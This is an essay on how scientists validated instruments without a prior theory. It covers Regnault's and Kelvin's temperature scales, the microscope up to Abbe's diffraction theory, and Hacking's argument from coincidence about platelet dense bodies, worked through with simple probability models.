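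Regnault's air thermometers measured the pressure of air sealed in a bulb, and he compared thermometers containing different amounts of air. Between melting ice and the highest temperature he compared, the pressure rose from 762.75 to 1,696.86 millimetres of mercury in the thermometer with more air, a factor of 2.2247, and from 583.07 to 1,296.72 in the one with less, a factor of 2.2240. After corrections, including one for the expansion of the bulb, these pressures gave temperatures of 339.68 and 339.39 degrees. The difference of 0.29 degrees was the largest in the series, and less than a twentieth of the difference between the two mercury thermometers at 350 degrees.

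Regnault's air thermometer contained a mercury thermometer, which measured the temperature of the air in the connecting tubes. He had just rejected mercury, but using it here carried little risk of circularity because the tubes held little air, mercury thermometers agree fairly well at the low temperatures found there, and any serious error would have had a chance to show up when he compared the final readings.

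### What agreement left open

Regnault's test could rule out a type of thermometer but could not prove one correct. If every air thermometer reading t were replaced with t²/100, the fixed points would stay at 0 and 100, but 50 would become 25 and 200 would become 400. Any two air thermometers that agreed before would still agree, so comparability gives no reason to prefer the original readings. Regnault had not shown that the pressure of air rises evenly with temperature. His comparisons also stopped at about 340°C.

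The test could also have failed to single out one type of thermometer, since every type might have failed it, or two types might have passed while disagreeing with each other. Regnault partly addressed the second possibility by comparing thermometers filled with different gases. Hydrogen and air thermometers agreed within 0.2 degrees, which he regarded as the limit of his accuracy. But a thermometer filled with sulphur dioxide, a gas that liquefies easily, read almost three degrees below an air thermometer at about 320°C.

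The agreement between hydrogen and the other gases was not perfect either. Pierre Chappuis, working later at the International Bureau of Weights and Measures near Paris, found that between 0 and 100°C nitrogen thermometers differed systematically from hydrogen ones by about a hundredth of a degree, and carbon dioxide thermometers by up to six hundredths. Regnault could not have detected differences that small. The agreement a thermometer needs depends on its use, and the agreement Regnault found was easily enough for steam engines.

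### Kelvin corrects the air thermometer

William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, admired Regnault's work but wanted a scale that did not depend on any particular substance. In *On an Absolute Thermometric Scale* (1848), he called the air scale "an arbitrary series of numbered points of reference" and proposed a new one based on Sadi Carnot's theory of heat engines. Carnot had argued that the work a perfect engine gets from a given quantity of heat depends only on the temperatures between which it runs, whether it uses air, steam or anything else. Thomson defined the degree so that a unit of heat passing down one degree in such an engine would produce the same amount of work anywhere on the scale. He calculated the new scale from Regnault's data on steam, which Regnault had measured in degrees of the air thermometer.

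The resulting scale had the same fixed points as the air scale, but 200 degrees on the air thermometer became about 180. Thomson had also assumed, like Carnot, that an engine passes on all the heat it takes in. James Joule's experiments persuaded him that part of the heat turns into work, and in 1854 he adopted a new definition of temperature, in which T₁/T₂ = Q₁/Q₂ for a perfect engine that takes in heat Q₁ at temperature T₁ and gives out Q₂ at T₂. A perfect engine running between boiling water and melting ice would give out about 732 units of heat for every 1,000 it took in. If the two points are set 100 degrees apart, melting ice is about 273 degrees above absolute zero.

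Nobody can build a perfect engine, but a thermometer filled with an ideal gas would give the same absolute scale. An ideal gas keeps its temperature when forced through a narrow opening, whereas air cools slightly. Joule and Thomson measured this cooling in *On the Thermal Effects of Fluids in Motion* and used it to calculate how far an air thermometer departs from the absolute scale. According to NYU's notes, they found that it read about 0.04 degrees too high at 40°C and 0.41 degrees too low at 300°C.

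At 300°C this error was larger than any difference Regnault had found between his air thermometers, even at 340°C. All of his thermometers shared the error, so comparing more of the same kind would not have revealed it.

The small size of the corrections is weaker evidence for the air thermometer than it looks, because Thomson chose between definitions and adopted the second partly because experiments had shown that it would nearly match the air scale. His theory therefore did not independently produce Regnault's numbers, but it did give a reason for correcting all gases to a single scale and a way to calculate the correction for each.

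### Using a thermometer to correct itself

The corrections still depended on thermometers of the old kind. In 1887 Hugh Callendar and Henri Le Chatelier wrote the behaviour of a real gas as pv = (1 − φ)RT, where v is its volume, R a constant and φ a small departure from the ideal. The Joule–Thomson experiments gave φ = 0.001173(p/p₀)(T₀/T)³ for air, where p₀ is standard pressure and T₀ the absolute temperature of melting ice. Finding T required φ, which itself depended on T, so they put the uncorrected air temperature into the formula for φ, corrected the thermometer, and repeated the process if necessary.

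This works because φ is small, about 0.00013 at 300°C and standard pressure. An air thermometer that is wrong by 0.41 degrees at that temperature has an error of 0.07 percent in absolute temperature, which changes φ by about 0.2 percent. The corrected temperature is off by less than 0.0002 degrees. The coefficient 0.001173 also came from experiments with ordinary thermometers, but even a one percent error in it would shift the result by less than a thousandth of a degree.

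Chang calls this kind of process epistemic iteration. People use a system of knowledge they have reason to suspect is imperfect to produce a better one. NYU's notes include his comparison with scratched glasses, through which he can see well enough to find the scratches. Mercury was the accepted standard when Regnault began, and he used it in his apparatus but still rejected it. In a vicious circle, the starting assumption would have been bound to survive.

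Chang measures the progress by improvements such as greater accuracy, consistency and scope, since nobody can compare a temperature scale directly with the truth. He also holds that absolute temperatures have no definite values until someone finds a successful way to measure them. This claim is harder to accept, but the rest of his account does not need it. Someone who thinks an oven has a definite temperature before anyone measures it can still agree that people used imperfect thermometers to make better ones.

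Repeated corrections may not converge. Newton's method for solving equations, which uses each guess to calculate the next, can likewise move away from the answer if the first guess is bad. Chang therefore thinks that one should check, for each gas, that the corrections get smaller, whereas Joule and Thomson stopped after one round.

Sometimes there is no formula to repeat, so people have to compare different instruments. When Cavendish designed an experiment to find the freezing point of mercury, he had to assume that mercury keeps contracting regularly until it freezes, which nobody had shown. *How scientists made temperature measurable* (Granados Mateo, 2026) describes how Claude Pouillet later connected an air thermometer, alcohol thermometers and a thermocouple, which turns a temperature difference into an electric current. These instruments put the freezing point at around −40°C, and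 the modern value is −38.8°C.

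## The light microscope before and after Abbe's theory

Regnault could compare air thermometers without knowing what heat is. Similarly, people used microscopes for two centuries without knowing how they form images of very fine detail, though they knew that lenses bend light and magnify. In 1873 Ernst Abbe, a physicist who worked with the instrument maker Carl Zeiss in Jena, gave the first correct explanation. By then biologists had accepted much of what they saw through microscopes and had rejected some of it as artifact.

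### Little animals in pepper water

In the 1670s Antoni van Leeuwenhoek, a draper in Delft, wrote to the Royal Society of London that water in which pepper had soaked contained enormous numbers of tiny animals. He made his own microscopes, each with a single small lens, and kept his best methods to himself. Nehemiah Grew, an experienced microscopist, looked for the animals on the Society's behalf in the spring of 1677 but did not find them. People who had looked at Leeuwenhoek's samples then wrote to London in his support. According to Lens on Leeuwenhoek's *1677*, two Lutheran pastors reported at least 200 creatures in a small portion of water, and a medical student as many as 20,000.

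The members wanted to see the animals for themselves, and in October they turned to Robert Hooke, whose illustrated *Micrographia* (1665) had been a best seller. Lens on Leeuwenhoek's *Hooke's Three Tries* reproduces the minutes of his attempts. On 1 November Hooke showed the members pump water in glass pipes, some a tenth as thick as a hair, which acted as extra lenses when full. Nobody saw any animals. On 8 November he brought a better microscope and rainwater in which pepper had stood for two or three days, but again nobody saw any. By 15 November the pepper water was nine or ten days old and full of animals swimming about. Nine named members saw them, including the architect Christopher Wren, and the minutes record "that there could be no fallacy in the appearance".

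Hooke's early failures to see the animals Leeuwenhoek described made his later success more convincing. He wrote afterwards that he had been certain his microscope could show things much smaller. When he saw none, he wondered whether the microscope was worse than he thought, whether November was the wrong season, or whether the animals bred in Holland but not in England. Five or six days later, on a warm day, he looked at the same water again and found them. A flaw in the lens should have produced the same shapes when the water was fresher. The animals also swam with their larger end forward, which drifting specks of dirt would be unlikely to do.

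The members still disagreed about where the animals came from. Lens on Leeuwenhoek's *Robert Hooke finally succeeded in replicating Leeuwenhoek's observations of little animals* adds a missing part of the minutes from Hooke's manuscript. Wren and Thomas Henshaw thought the animals had not come from eggs or parents of their own kind. Hooke thought they might have hatched from eggs in the air or on the pepper, and Wren suggested baking the pepper first to see whether the animals still appeared.

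According to the manuscript, Hooke lit the pipes with a candle at a glancing angle rather than from straight behind. Lighting may have mattered in Delft too, since Hacking guesses that Leeuwenhoek's secret was how he lit specimens rather than how he made lenses.

### Why the images were blurred

Simple lenses have two main faults, which grow worse as the lens gets stronger. The first, spherical aberration, occurs because lens makers polish by rubbing at random, which produces a spherical surface, and a sphere does not bring all rays to one point. A ray bends according to the sine of the angle at which it meets the glass. At 5 degrees the sine differs from the angle (in radians) by about 0.1 percent, so rays near the middle of the lens meet at almost the same point. At 30 degrees the difference is 4.5 percent, so rays through the rim focus closer to the lens, and a point on the specimen appears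 blurred.

Chromatic aberration arises because glass bends blue light more than red. A crown glass lens that focuses red light at 10 millimetres focuses blue light at about 9.85, so a sharp red image has a blue blur on top of it.

Microscope makers put a small aperture behind the objective, much as Galileo had covered the rims of his telescope lenses. Bracegirdle (1977), in *J. J. Lister and the Establishment of Histology*, points out that this reduced the aberrations but also made the image dimmer and less detailed. Combining crown glass with flint glass, which spreads colours more strongly, was a better way to correct the colour errors, because those of the two glasses nearly cancel. Telescope makers had managed this by 1760, but microscope lenses are much smaller and proved harder to correct. In 1824 the physicist Augustin Fresnel reported that the newest colour-corrected microscopes were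 no better than the old kind at magnifications above 200.

Bracegirdle says that Xavier Bichat, the French anatomist who helped to found the study of tissues, distrusted the microscope and never used it, preferring dissection and chemical tests. Hacking goes further, saying that in 1800 Bichat would not allow one in his laboratory. Bichat's reason was that when people look at something obscure, each of them sees it in his own way. He was complaining that observations did not converge. If people see different things in the same tissue, at least some of them are seeing something other than the tissue.

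Foland (2014), in *The Body through the Lens*, describes one such disagreement from the 1770s, about the shape of red blood cells. Giovanni Della Torre, a physician in Naples, had argued that they were spheres, and William Hewson found that they were discs, hollowed in the middle. Both men used the same type of microscope, but Hewson, who was right, used weaker lenses.

Hacking thinks Bichat's ban on the microscope in 1800 was perfectly sensible, because the instrument mostly revealed artifacts of its own optics. Foland disagrees about the optics. Foland repeated early observations with antique microscopes and modern samples, concluded that aberrations had not limited the microscopes' usefulness, and found that some eighteenth-century instruments could even show bacteria. But the images often looked unlike the early printed illustrations, and Foland attributes much of the difference to what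 observers expected to see. If so, Bichat had good reason to distrust what observers reported, even if the lenses were decent.

### Globules

In 1823 Henri Milne-Edwards reported that all animal tissues consisted of globules about 1/300 of a millimetre across. In London, Everard Home concluded from Francis Bauer's observations that a muscle filament is a string of blood globules. *On the Elementary Structure of the Muscular Fibre*, a nineteenth-century paper in the Royal Society's *Philosophical Transactions*, names several French authorities who agreed with Home.

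The agreement between observers in two countries was weaker evidence than it seemed, because their errors were not independent. Bracegirdle explains the globules as diffraction effects from the small apertures that makers used to reduce aberration. Diffraction had also produced the false discs of Galileo's stars.

Joseph Jackson Lister, a wine merchant who improved microscopes in his spare time, found a way to use wider apertures. He discovered that a colour-corrected lens has two points, now called aplanatic foci, where its spherical aberration is very small. If an object sits at one of them, the lens forms a clean image at the other. Lister placed a second lens with one of its own aplanatic foci at this image, so it could magnify the image again with little added blur.

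In 1827 Joseph Jackson Lister and the physician Thomas Hodgkin published a description of blood and animal tissues that differed greatly from Milne-Edwards's. They rejected the globules he had described and reported, correctly, that human red blood cells have no nucleus.

Bracegirdle tested Lister's surviving 1826 microscope and photographed muscle through it. The photographs showed the stripes across the fibres clearly, with no globules, though his modern, stained specimen had more contrast than any that Hodgkin and Lister had. An X-ray showed that the objective had one group of lenses, not the two that Lister's discovery called for, so Bracegirdle supposes that a stronger objective once came with the instrument. The surviving objective still had almost no aberration and performed as well as a modern one of similar power.

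The dispute over whether tissue consisted of globules continued long after researchers had better microscopes. Wilk's *Reconstructing the History of the Globule Hypothesis* examines the usual account, in which those microscopes immediately showed researchers the true structure of tissue. In 1842, Barry's *On Fibre* reported that physiologists still differed widely over whether fibres consisted of globules, and Barry accepted neither view. Hacking says that serious debates about globules continued into the 1860s. Someone who saw no globules through an expensive new lens still had to persuade others that the lens was better.

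### Insect scales, diatoms and ruled glass

Microscopists could compare lenses by looking through them at something very hard to see. Around 1830 the physician C. R. Goring and the optician Andrew Pritchard borrowed this idea from astronomers, who judged telescopes by whether they could separate close double stars. Goring and Pritchard's test objects included the scales of butterfly wings. Later microscopists preferred diatoms, single-celled algae whose glassy shells carry fine, regular markings. A user could judge a lens by whether it showed the markings, without measuring each of its faults.

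If one lens shows lines on an insect scale and another shows a smooth surface, the first is probably better, even if nobody knows what the lines are. This assumes only that the lens did not create the lines. But if both lenses show lines, and one shows twice as many, the user has to know the true structure to say which is right. Nobody could see a diatom's finest markings except through a microscope, so testing microscopes on them was circular, as testing the first thermometers had been.

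Experience did not remove the problem. *Test Objects in Victorian Microscopy*, a paper given at a 2026 conference, reports that microscopists used the objects to train beginners as well as to judge lenses, and that experts disagreed about how difficult the objects were. Someone who has learned from a book how many lines to expect may keep adjusting the light until that many appear.

Friedrich Nobert, a German instrument maker, wanted a man-made standard because natural objects vary too much, according to Florida State University's *Friedrich Adolf Nobert (1806-1881)*. He cut parallel lines into glass with a machine for dividing circles into very small angles. His first test plate had ten bands, with lines from about 2.3 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) apart down to about 0.56. The lines in the finest band of his last plate were only 0.11 micrometres apart.

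The settings of Nobert's machine gave the spacing of the lines without a microscope, so an observer could count the lines in a band and compare the number with the maker's. This is calibration in the strict sense. In *Nobert's Test Plate, Moller's Diatom Type Slide, and Modern Microscopes*, written in 1869, Abbott recommended the plate for comparing lenses from different makers. The plate was less dependable in its finest bands. Critics doubted that any machine could cut two bands exactly alike, and if an observer saw no lines in a very fine band, either the lens or the plate could be at fault.

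### How Abbe explained the image

Zeiss disliked making lenses by trial and error. According to ZEISS Campus' *Carl Zeiss*, he wanted to compute every dimension before anyone shaped the glass, and he recruited Abbe to make that possible. Abbe worked out why even a lens free of aberration cannot show arbitrarily fine detail, as it could if light only travelled in straight lines and bent at each surface. He used a specimen much like Nobert's plates, a grating of evenly spaced lines.

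1. **The specimen diffracts the light.** Part of the light goes straight through as a central beam. The rest leaves in pairs of beams on either side, called the first order, the second order and so on. In air their angles follow the equation for a spectrometer's grating, d sin θ = mλ, where m is the order. Finer lines send the beams out at wider angles.
2. **The lens collects some of the beams.** It accepts light only within a cone. The numerical aperture measures the width of the cone and equals n sin α, where α is half the cone's angle and n is the refractive index of whatever lies between specimen and lens.
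3. **The collected beams form the image.** They meet again in the image and interfere. Where crest meets crest the image is bright, and where crest meets trough it is dark. The central beam and a first-order beam together make stripes with the correct spacing. The central beam alone makes an even patch of light.

Evennett's *Diffraction and the Microscope Image* illustrates the first step with waves spreading from two points. The waves reinforce each other straight ahead and in any direction where one set lags the other by a whole number of wavelengths. The closer together the points are, the further apart these directions spread.

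To show the lines at all, the lens has to collect the central beam and at least one first-order beam. If the light comes from straight behind the specimen, this works for spacings down to λ divided by the numerical aperture. Tilting the light does better. The central beam can then enter at one edge of the lens and a first-order beam at the opposite edge, which doubles the usable angle. The smallest spacing that the lens can resolve becomes

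d = λ / (2 × numerical aperture).

For green light of 550 nanometres and a numerical aperture of 1.4, d is 550/2.8, or about 196 nanometres. An aperture of 1.4 requires oil between the specimen and the lens, because n is 1 in air and the sine of an angle is never more than 1.

The formula fits the globule dispute well. For a spacing of 3.3 micrometres, the size of Milne-Edwards's globules, it gives a numerical aperture of about 0.08, which a small hole behind the lens could easily produce. Bracegirdle measured a numerical aperture of 0.16 for Lister's surviving objective, which gives a limit of 1.7 micrometres. That is just small enough to resolve the stripes of muscle, which are usually 2 to 2.5 micrometres apart.

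### Making lines appear and disappear

Abbe also designed a demonstration of the theory. *Pioneers in Optics* describes a kit that he proposed in 1876 and Zeiss sold for many years, for use with an objective of numerical aperture 0.17. The user looks at a grating, then puts stops with narrow slits into the objective to block some of the beams.

One stop lets only the central beam through, and the lines vanish even though the grating is still in focus. Another stop has three slits, which pass the central beam and the two second-order beams but block the first-order beams. The lines then reappear twice as close together as they really are.

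The equation in step 1 explains the doubling. Second-order beams from lines 8 micrometres apart leave at the same angle as first-order beams from lines 4 micrometres apart. When the first-order beams are blocked, the light reaching the image has the same pattern as light from a grating with half the spacing.

The false lines are sharp and regular, and someone judging lenses by the fineness of the lines might even prefer this image to the true one. To rule out such an artifact, microscopists needed to know which beams had entered the lens. Repeating the observation or asking a colleague to look would not have helped, because anyone who uses the same stop will see the same lines.

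Near the resolution limit, even correctly spaced lines in the image reveal little about the specimen. If only the central and first-order beams enter the lens, the image is a set of smooth stripes, whether the specimen has grooves, ridges or rows of dots too close together to separate. Microscopists who argued over the finest markings on diatoms could not have settled the matter by polishing the same lens better. The lines in the finest band on Nobert's last plate were 110 nanometres apart, too close to resolve with visible light, so any lines an observer saw there were artifacts.

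### Microscopes made and believed without Abbe

Many microscopists were slow to accept the theory. Hacking traces their reluctance through editions of Simon Gage's *The Microscope*, a standard American textbook. In the 1916 edition, Gage conceded that Abbe's experiments were very striking but said that the same conditions never arose in ordinary use of a microscope.

The objection had some merit, since a stained cell is not a grating and users often light it with a wide cone of light rather than a narrow beam. But in 1896 Lord Rayleigh had already treated the specimen instead as a collection of separate shining points. He obtained a limit of 0.61λ divided by the numerical aperture, which is about 240 nanometres for the lens in the earlier example. The exact limit depends on the lighting and on what counts as separating two things, but both calculations show that the detail a microscope can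 resolve is limited.

Hacking also says that by 1910 the best English microscopes resolved as well as Zeiss's or better, although their makers relied on experience and took only a few ideas from Abbe. He gives no measurements to support this. His description of the makers as untheoretical fits badly with Bracegirdle's history. Lister had published his rule for combining lenses in 1830, so English makers had a useful theory of aberration even though they could do without a theory of diffraction.

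Even if Hacking is right about the best instruments, a craftsman who makes one superb lens has not solved the problem Zeiss gave Abbe. Peckham (2024) calls the theory of image formation the key to building microscopes reproducibly. Reproducibility matters more to someone ordering an ordinary microscope from a catalogue than to the owner of the best one in London.

Hacking is more convincing about the images. People went on believing in Leeuwenhoek's animals, red blood cells and muscle fibres after Abbe changed the explanation of how the microscope made them visible. Hacking takes this as evidence that their confidence did not come from theory. He adds that the most immediate cause of the surge of discoveries after 1860 was aniline dyes, which made transparent tissue visible, rather than optics.

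Abbe's own theory gives another explanation for the survival of the images, though. Coarse detail diffracts light into beams at small angles, and the lens collects nearly all of them, so the image is close to the one predicted by straight rays and bending at the surfaces. A red blood cell is 7 or 8 micrometres across, more than four times the limit for Lister's surviving objective. The old theory was nearly right about blood cells, although it was wrong about fine detail, much as Kepler's rule for refraction was nearly right at small angles. Users before Abbe had good reason to believe the larger structures they saw, but they could not have said below what size they should stop trusting the image.

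The formula also depends on assumptions that later physicists learned to avoid. The European Molecular Biology Laboratory notes that Abbe's limit stood for more than a century, until Stefan Hell, Eric Betzig and William Moerner overcame it. In Betzig's method, only a few fluorescent molecules in the specimen light up at a time. Each still makes a blurred spot about 200 nanometres wide, but the spots no longer overlap, so a computer can find the centre of each to within a few tens of nanometres. After thousands of rounds, the centres form a picture much sharper than any single image.

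## Dense bodies in blood platelets and Hacking's argument from coincidence

Blood platelets, the small cells that start a clot, contain dots about 150 nanometres across. That is just below Abbe's limit for visible light, so an ordinary light microscope can show where a glowing dot is but not its shape. Electron microscopes can show both, because electrons have a far shorter wavelength than light. Some time before 1981, Hacking watched a biologist compare the two kinds of picture, and the result became his main example of people believing an image for reasons other than theory.

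### The same platelet under two microscopes

Brian Bull first described the dots in 1966, according to Dupuis, Bordet and colleagues (2020) in *Platelet δ-Storage Pool Disease*. He reported round or tadpole-shaped bodies in whole platelets that he had neither stained nor treated with a chemical fixative. Microscopists called them dense bodies because electrons do not pass through them easily. According to Hacking, biologists guessed from the way the bodies moved and changed during disease that they mattered to how blood works. But the electron microscope might have produced them.

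Hacking's mentor in the laboratory, Richard Skaer, expected to prove that the dense bodies were artifacts. Hacking describes the experiment in enough detail to list its steps.

1. Fix slices of platelets on a tiny metal grid whose squares carry capital letters.
2. Photograph the slices with an electron microscope and pick out those with striking arrangements of dots.
3. Stain those slices and photograph them with a fluorescence microscope, which lights a specimen with one colour and shows only the light it gives back at another.
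4. Use the letters to find the same slice in both photographs, and compare.

The dots lay in the same arrangement in the same lettered square, and Skaer knew he had been wrong within five minutes of examining the finished photographs.

The two microscopes respond to different properties of the dots. Dense bodies block electrons because they contain calcium at about two moles per litre, roughly 800 times its concentration in blood plasma. Biologists commonly make them glow with mepacrine, an alkaline drug that collects inside them. Counts with mepacrine give about five bodies per platelet, and Dupuis and colleagues put the usual number at three to eight.

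Hacking cites no publication for the experiment. It may be connected with a 1981 paper by Skaer and two colleagues. The paper's title reports that mepacrine stains dense bodies and not lysosomes, the cell's digestive compartments. That finding is about the stain, whereas Hacking presents the experiment as a discovery about the dots.

A biologist who already trusts the electron microscope can use the matching photographs to learn what mepacrine marks. If the biologist trusts mepacrine instead, the same photographs show that the dots are not artifacts of the electron microscope. Hacking's argument is for someone who fully trusts neither, since two unreliable pictures would seldom match.

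He adds that nobody needs to know what dense bodies are to be persuaded by the match. In the years after Bull's report, researchers had already suggested that the bodies store the platelet's serotonin, which platelets release to activate their neighbours. This had evidently not convinced Skaer that the dots were real, so the photographs seem to have strengthened the case considerably.

### How unlikely is a chance match?

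Hacking writes that it would be a "preposterous coincidence" if two unrelated physical processes repeatedly produced the same arrangement of dots and the cell contained nothing of the kind. A simple model gives an idea of how preposterous. Divide the picture of a platelet into 100 cells, ten by ten. A platelet is two to four micrometres across, so each cell is about 0.3 micrometres wide, or twice the width of a dense body. Five dots in different cells can fall in

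C(100, 5) = 100! / (5! × 95!) = 75,287,520

ways. If an instrument scattered five spurious dots at random, the chance of its matching the other picture exactly would be about one in 75 million.

Real comparisons are less exact, because a slice can shift or stretch between photographs. If each dot may lie in the correct cell or in any of the eight cells around it, at most 9⁵ = 59,049 arrangements count as a match, and the chance of a coincidental match rises to as much as one in 1,275. The chance that two platelets both match by coincidence is at most about one in 1.6 million.

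Picking out striking arrangements in step 2 does not invalidate the calculation, because the biologist picks them before seeing the fluorescence picture. Taking many pairs of pictures and keeping only those that matched would invalidate it.

Hacking says his argument is much more local than the one philosophers have often made, that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were false. The name "dense body" means only something that shows up as dense, so he is not defending any theory of platelets. He wants to know whether the dots are in the specimen or come from the physical system that makes the picture, and he infers only that they are "not an artifact of the electron microscope".

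A match between the two microscopes cannot rule out an artifact that was in the slice before either one formed an image. A speck of dried salt, for example, might block electrons and also take up the stain. Both microscopes would then correctly show an object that the living platelet never contained. Electron microscopists made a similar mistake with bacterial mesosomes, which they once took for real structures in the cell. The dots also appeared in Bull's unfixed, unstained platelets, where neither a fixative nor a stain could have produced them.

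### What a common source of error does

The calculation of chance assumes that the two instruments err independently. A second small model allows for shared errors. Suppose each instrument shows a feature with probability h if the feature is real and f if it is not. With probability c, both pictures depend on a common source, such as the same faulty preparation, so the second picture repeats the first. Otherwise, the instruments succeed or fail independently.

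If the feature is real, the probability that both instruments show it is ch + (1 − c)h². If it is not real, the probability is cf + (1 − c)f². The ratio of the two is

LR = [ch + (1 − c)h²] / [cf + (1 − c)f²].

This is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the agreement is if the feature is real than if it is not. Multiplying someone's earlier odds that the feature is real by this ratio gives the odds they should hold afterwards. For example, suppose h = 0.9 and f = 0.1, and a sceptic like Skaer starts at odds of 1 to 9, or a probability of 0.10.

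| Probability of a common source, c | Likelihood ratio | Sceptic's new probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81 | 0.90 |
| 0.1 | 43 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 15.5 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 9 | 0.50 |

In the bottom row the second instrument adds nothing, since one instrument alone gives a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.1 = 9. In the second row, a common source with a probability of only one in ten nearly halves the likelihood ratio, because it nearly doubles how often the instruments agree on a false feature, from 1 percent to 1.9 percent, and hardly changes how often they agree on a real one.

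Matching a detailed arrangement helps much less than the figure of 75 million suggests. It makes independent false agreement practically impossible, so the term (1 − c)f² drops out. The term cf is unchanged, so nearly all the remaining doubt concerns a common source. The likelihood ratio rises only from 15.5 to 17 when c is 0.5, but from 74 to about 810 when c is 0.01.

Adding more instruments does not remove this doubt either. Hacking imagines looking at one object through twelve kinds of microscope. If all twelve were independent, their agreement would have a likelihood ratio of 9¹², or about 280 billion. If there is a one-in-ten chance that all twelve depend on a common source, the ratio falls to 34, lower than the 43 for two instruments. If twelve independent instruments each missed a real feature one time in ten, all twelve would find it only 28 percent of the time, so unanimity is some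 evidence of a common source.

The values of h and f in the example are invented, and real ones can be much less favourable. Van Asten, Blaauwgeers and colleagues (2020), in *Flow cytometric mepacrine fluorescence can be used for the exclusion of platelet dense granule deficiency*, tested mepacrine uptake in patients with a tendency to bleed. Normal uptake was good evidence against a deficiency, since 97 percent of the patients with a normal result did not have one. But only 35 percent of the patients with an abnormal result had a deficiency. These figures imply that about a quarter of the patients had a deficiency, so an abnormal result had a likelihood ratio of only about 1.7. The test measures how brightly whole platelets glow as they pass a detector, so it gives no arrangement of dots to compare with another picture.

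### Could the microscopes have been tuned to agree?

Hacking was arguing against Bas van Fraassen, whose position the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes in *Constructive Empiricism*. Van Fraassen holds that accepting a scientific theory requires believing only what it says about observable things, which he limits to what people can perceive with their unaided senses. Jupiter's moons are observable because someone could travel there and look, but dense bodies are not, because nobody can shrink to the size of a platelet. On this view, a person can use microscopes every day and remain agnostic about whether dense bodies exist.

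Van Fraassen replied to Hacking in the 1985 essay collection *Images of Science*. He suggested that people may have adjusted one kind of microscope until its pictures matched those of another, which would explain the agreement. Microscopists certainly do something like this, since they judge a new instrument partly by whether it shows structures they already believe in.

How much this matters depends on what the pictures agree about. Changing the focus or contrast affects the whole picture, so it cannot move five dots in a previously unexamined platelet to the places where another microscope will show them. Microscopists could more plausibly produce agreement by choosing among stains, and Hacking mentions that dense bodies do not show up under every technique.

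Suppose a biologist tries 20 stains, and each has a one-in-ten chance of producing spurious dots. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88 percent, so a biologist who wants only a second method that also shows dots will probably find one. But if the dots have to lie in the same places, the chance of success in 20 attempts is only about one in 38 million. Skaer was also hoping for a mismatch, so he had no motive to keep adjusting until the pictures agreed.

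Van Fraassen has another reply that does not depend on how anyone adjusted the microscopes. He rejects inference to the best explanation, the rule that people should believe the best available explanation, partly because every explanation they have thought of may be wrong. He can accept that the two pictures are alike because both were made from the same specimen, without accepting that either portrays it correctly. Hacking denies that he is explaining anything, but this is hard to accept because he infers a structure in the cell from the match by dismissing the other ways the match could have arisen.

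The likelihood ratio makes that comparison explicit, but it does not refute van Fraassen, because it changes a probability that someone already assigns to the dots being real, and he can decline to assign one. Seager (1995), in *Ground Truth and Virtual Reality*, calls van Fraassen's reply "formally correct yet fundamentally unsatisfying". Duncan and Lugg (1988), in *Critical Notice*, are more sympathetic to him. They think Hacking has changed the subject, since Hacking asks how microscopists tell real structures from artifacts, while van Fraassen asks what anyone is justified in believing about the structures microscopists call real.

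Van Fraassen later went further in *CE Now*, inviting readers to notice that they could accept everything they ordinarily observe and still be agnostic about the existence of light. Feser (2026) summarises van Fraassen's later view as holding that microscopes produce "public hallucinations" comparable to the reflection of a tree in water. However, a person can look at the tree as well as its reflection, but can compare the image of a dense body only with other images. Feser, who defends realism, answers that the two cases differ in important ways.

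Van Fraassen attributes the usefulness of microscopes to regularities among things that people can observe. For example, patients with Hermansky–Pudlak syndrome, an inherited disease, have pale skin and eyes and bleed too easily, and electron micrographs of their platelets show almost none of the dots identified as dense bodies. A doctor who was agnostic about dense bodies could use that regularity to make the same diagnosis as a doctor who believed in them. Both would need to know whether the lack of dots was due to the patient's blood or a badly adjusted microscope.

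### The grid that people made

Hacking answers people who doubt microscope images in general by turning from the platelets to the lettered grid. Someone draws a large grid in pen and ink and writes a letter in the corner of each square. A manufacturer shrinks the drawing photographically and deposits metal on the result to make a tiny disc. Viewed through almost any kind of microscope, the disc shows the original shapes and letters. Hacking says he knows the image is correct because people made the grid to be that way.

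This is calibration on a manufactured object, as with Nobert's ruled glass. According to Duncan and Lugg, van Fraassen objected that Hacking assumes that photographic reduction produces a tiny grid. Hacking comes close to admitting this when he writes that the manufacturing process is reliable because people can check its results with a microscope. He then seems to be checking the microscope against a grid that was itself checked with a microscope.

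The circle is less serious than it looks, because people can make the reduction in stages. They can compare a half-size copy with the original by eye, then a quarter-size copy with the half-size one. The grids that Dupuis and colleagues specify for counting dense bodies have 200 bars to the inch, or one every 127 micrometres, which a person with good sight can just make out. A magnifying glass shows the bars more clearly, and its user can check the glass on objects large enough to see without it. As with the thermometers, each step relies on a method that the previous step has tested.

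A more important limitation of the grid is that its bars are about 850 times as far apart as a dense body is wide. A microscope can be accurate for coarse objects and misleading near its limit of resolution, so a correct picture of the bars is weak evidence about dots 150 nanometres wide. In a related point about extrapolation, Van Fraassen accepted that Hacking could hold the grid with tweezers but said that an electron is "so unimaginably different" that the argument does not carry over to it.

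### Needles, chemicals and missing dots

People also come to believe what a microscope shows by interfering with the specimen. Hacking describes pushing a fine glass needle into a cell while he watches through the microscope. As he turns a screw on a plunger that he can hold and can see without the microscope, fluid oozes from the tip of the needle inside the cell. Sometimes he bursts the cell and has to start again. He compares this process to George Berkeley's 1709 theory that people learn to see depth by moving about and touching things.

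Intervention is good evidence that the image depends on the specimen, because turning a screw would not change a smear on the lens. It is weaker evidence that the image has the right proportions. If a microscope stretched everything to twice its proper width, it would stretch the needle and the drop of fluid too, and the drop would still appear when the screw turned.

Needles of this kind are also too blunt for dense bodies, since a typical tip is about half a micrometre wide, three times the width of a dense body. Biologists can instead use a suitable substance to activate the platelet, which makes it expel the contents of its dense bodies. If the dots are stores of serotonin and calcium, activation should reduce their number and release serotonin that a chemist can measure without a microscope.

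Inherited disease provides a similar comparison without experimental intervention. In Hermansky–Pudlak syndrome, mutations disrupt the cell's machinery for making dense bodies, so the dots are largely missing from electron micrographs. Biologists who stained one patient's platelets with mepacrine also found very few glowing granules. If the dots were dirt on the microscope grid, a mutation in the patient's genes would not make them rarer. Hacking puts much weight on this kind of evidence, and writes that microscopists are "more convinced" by agreement with biochemistry than by the physics of their instruments.

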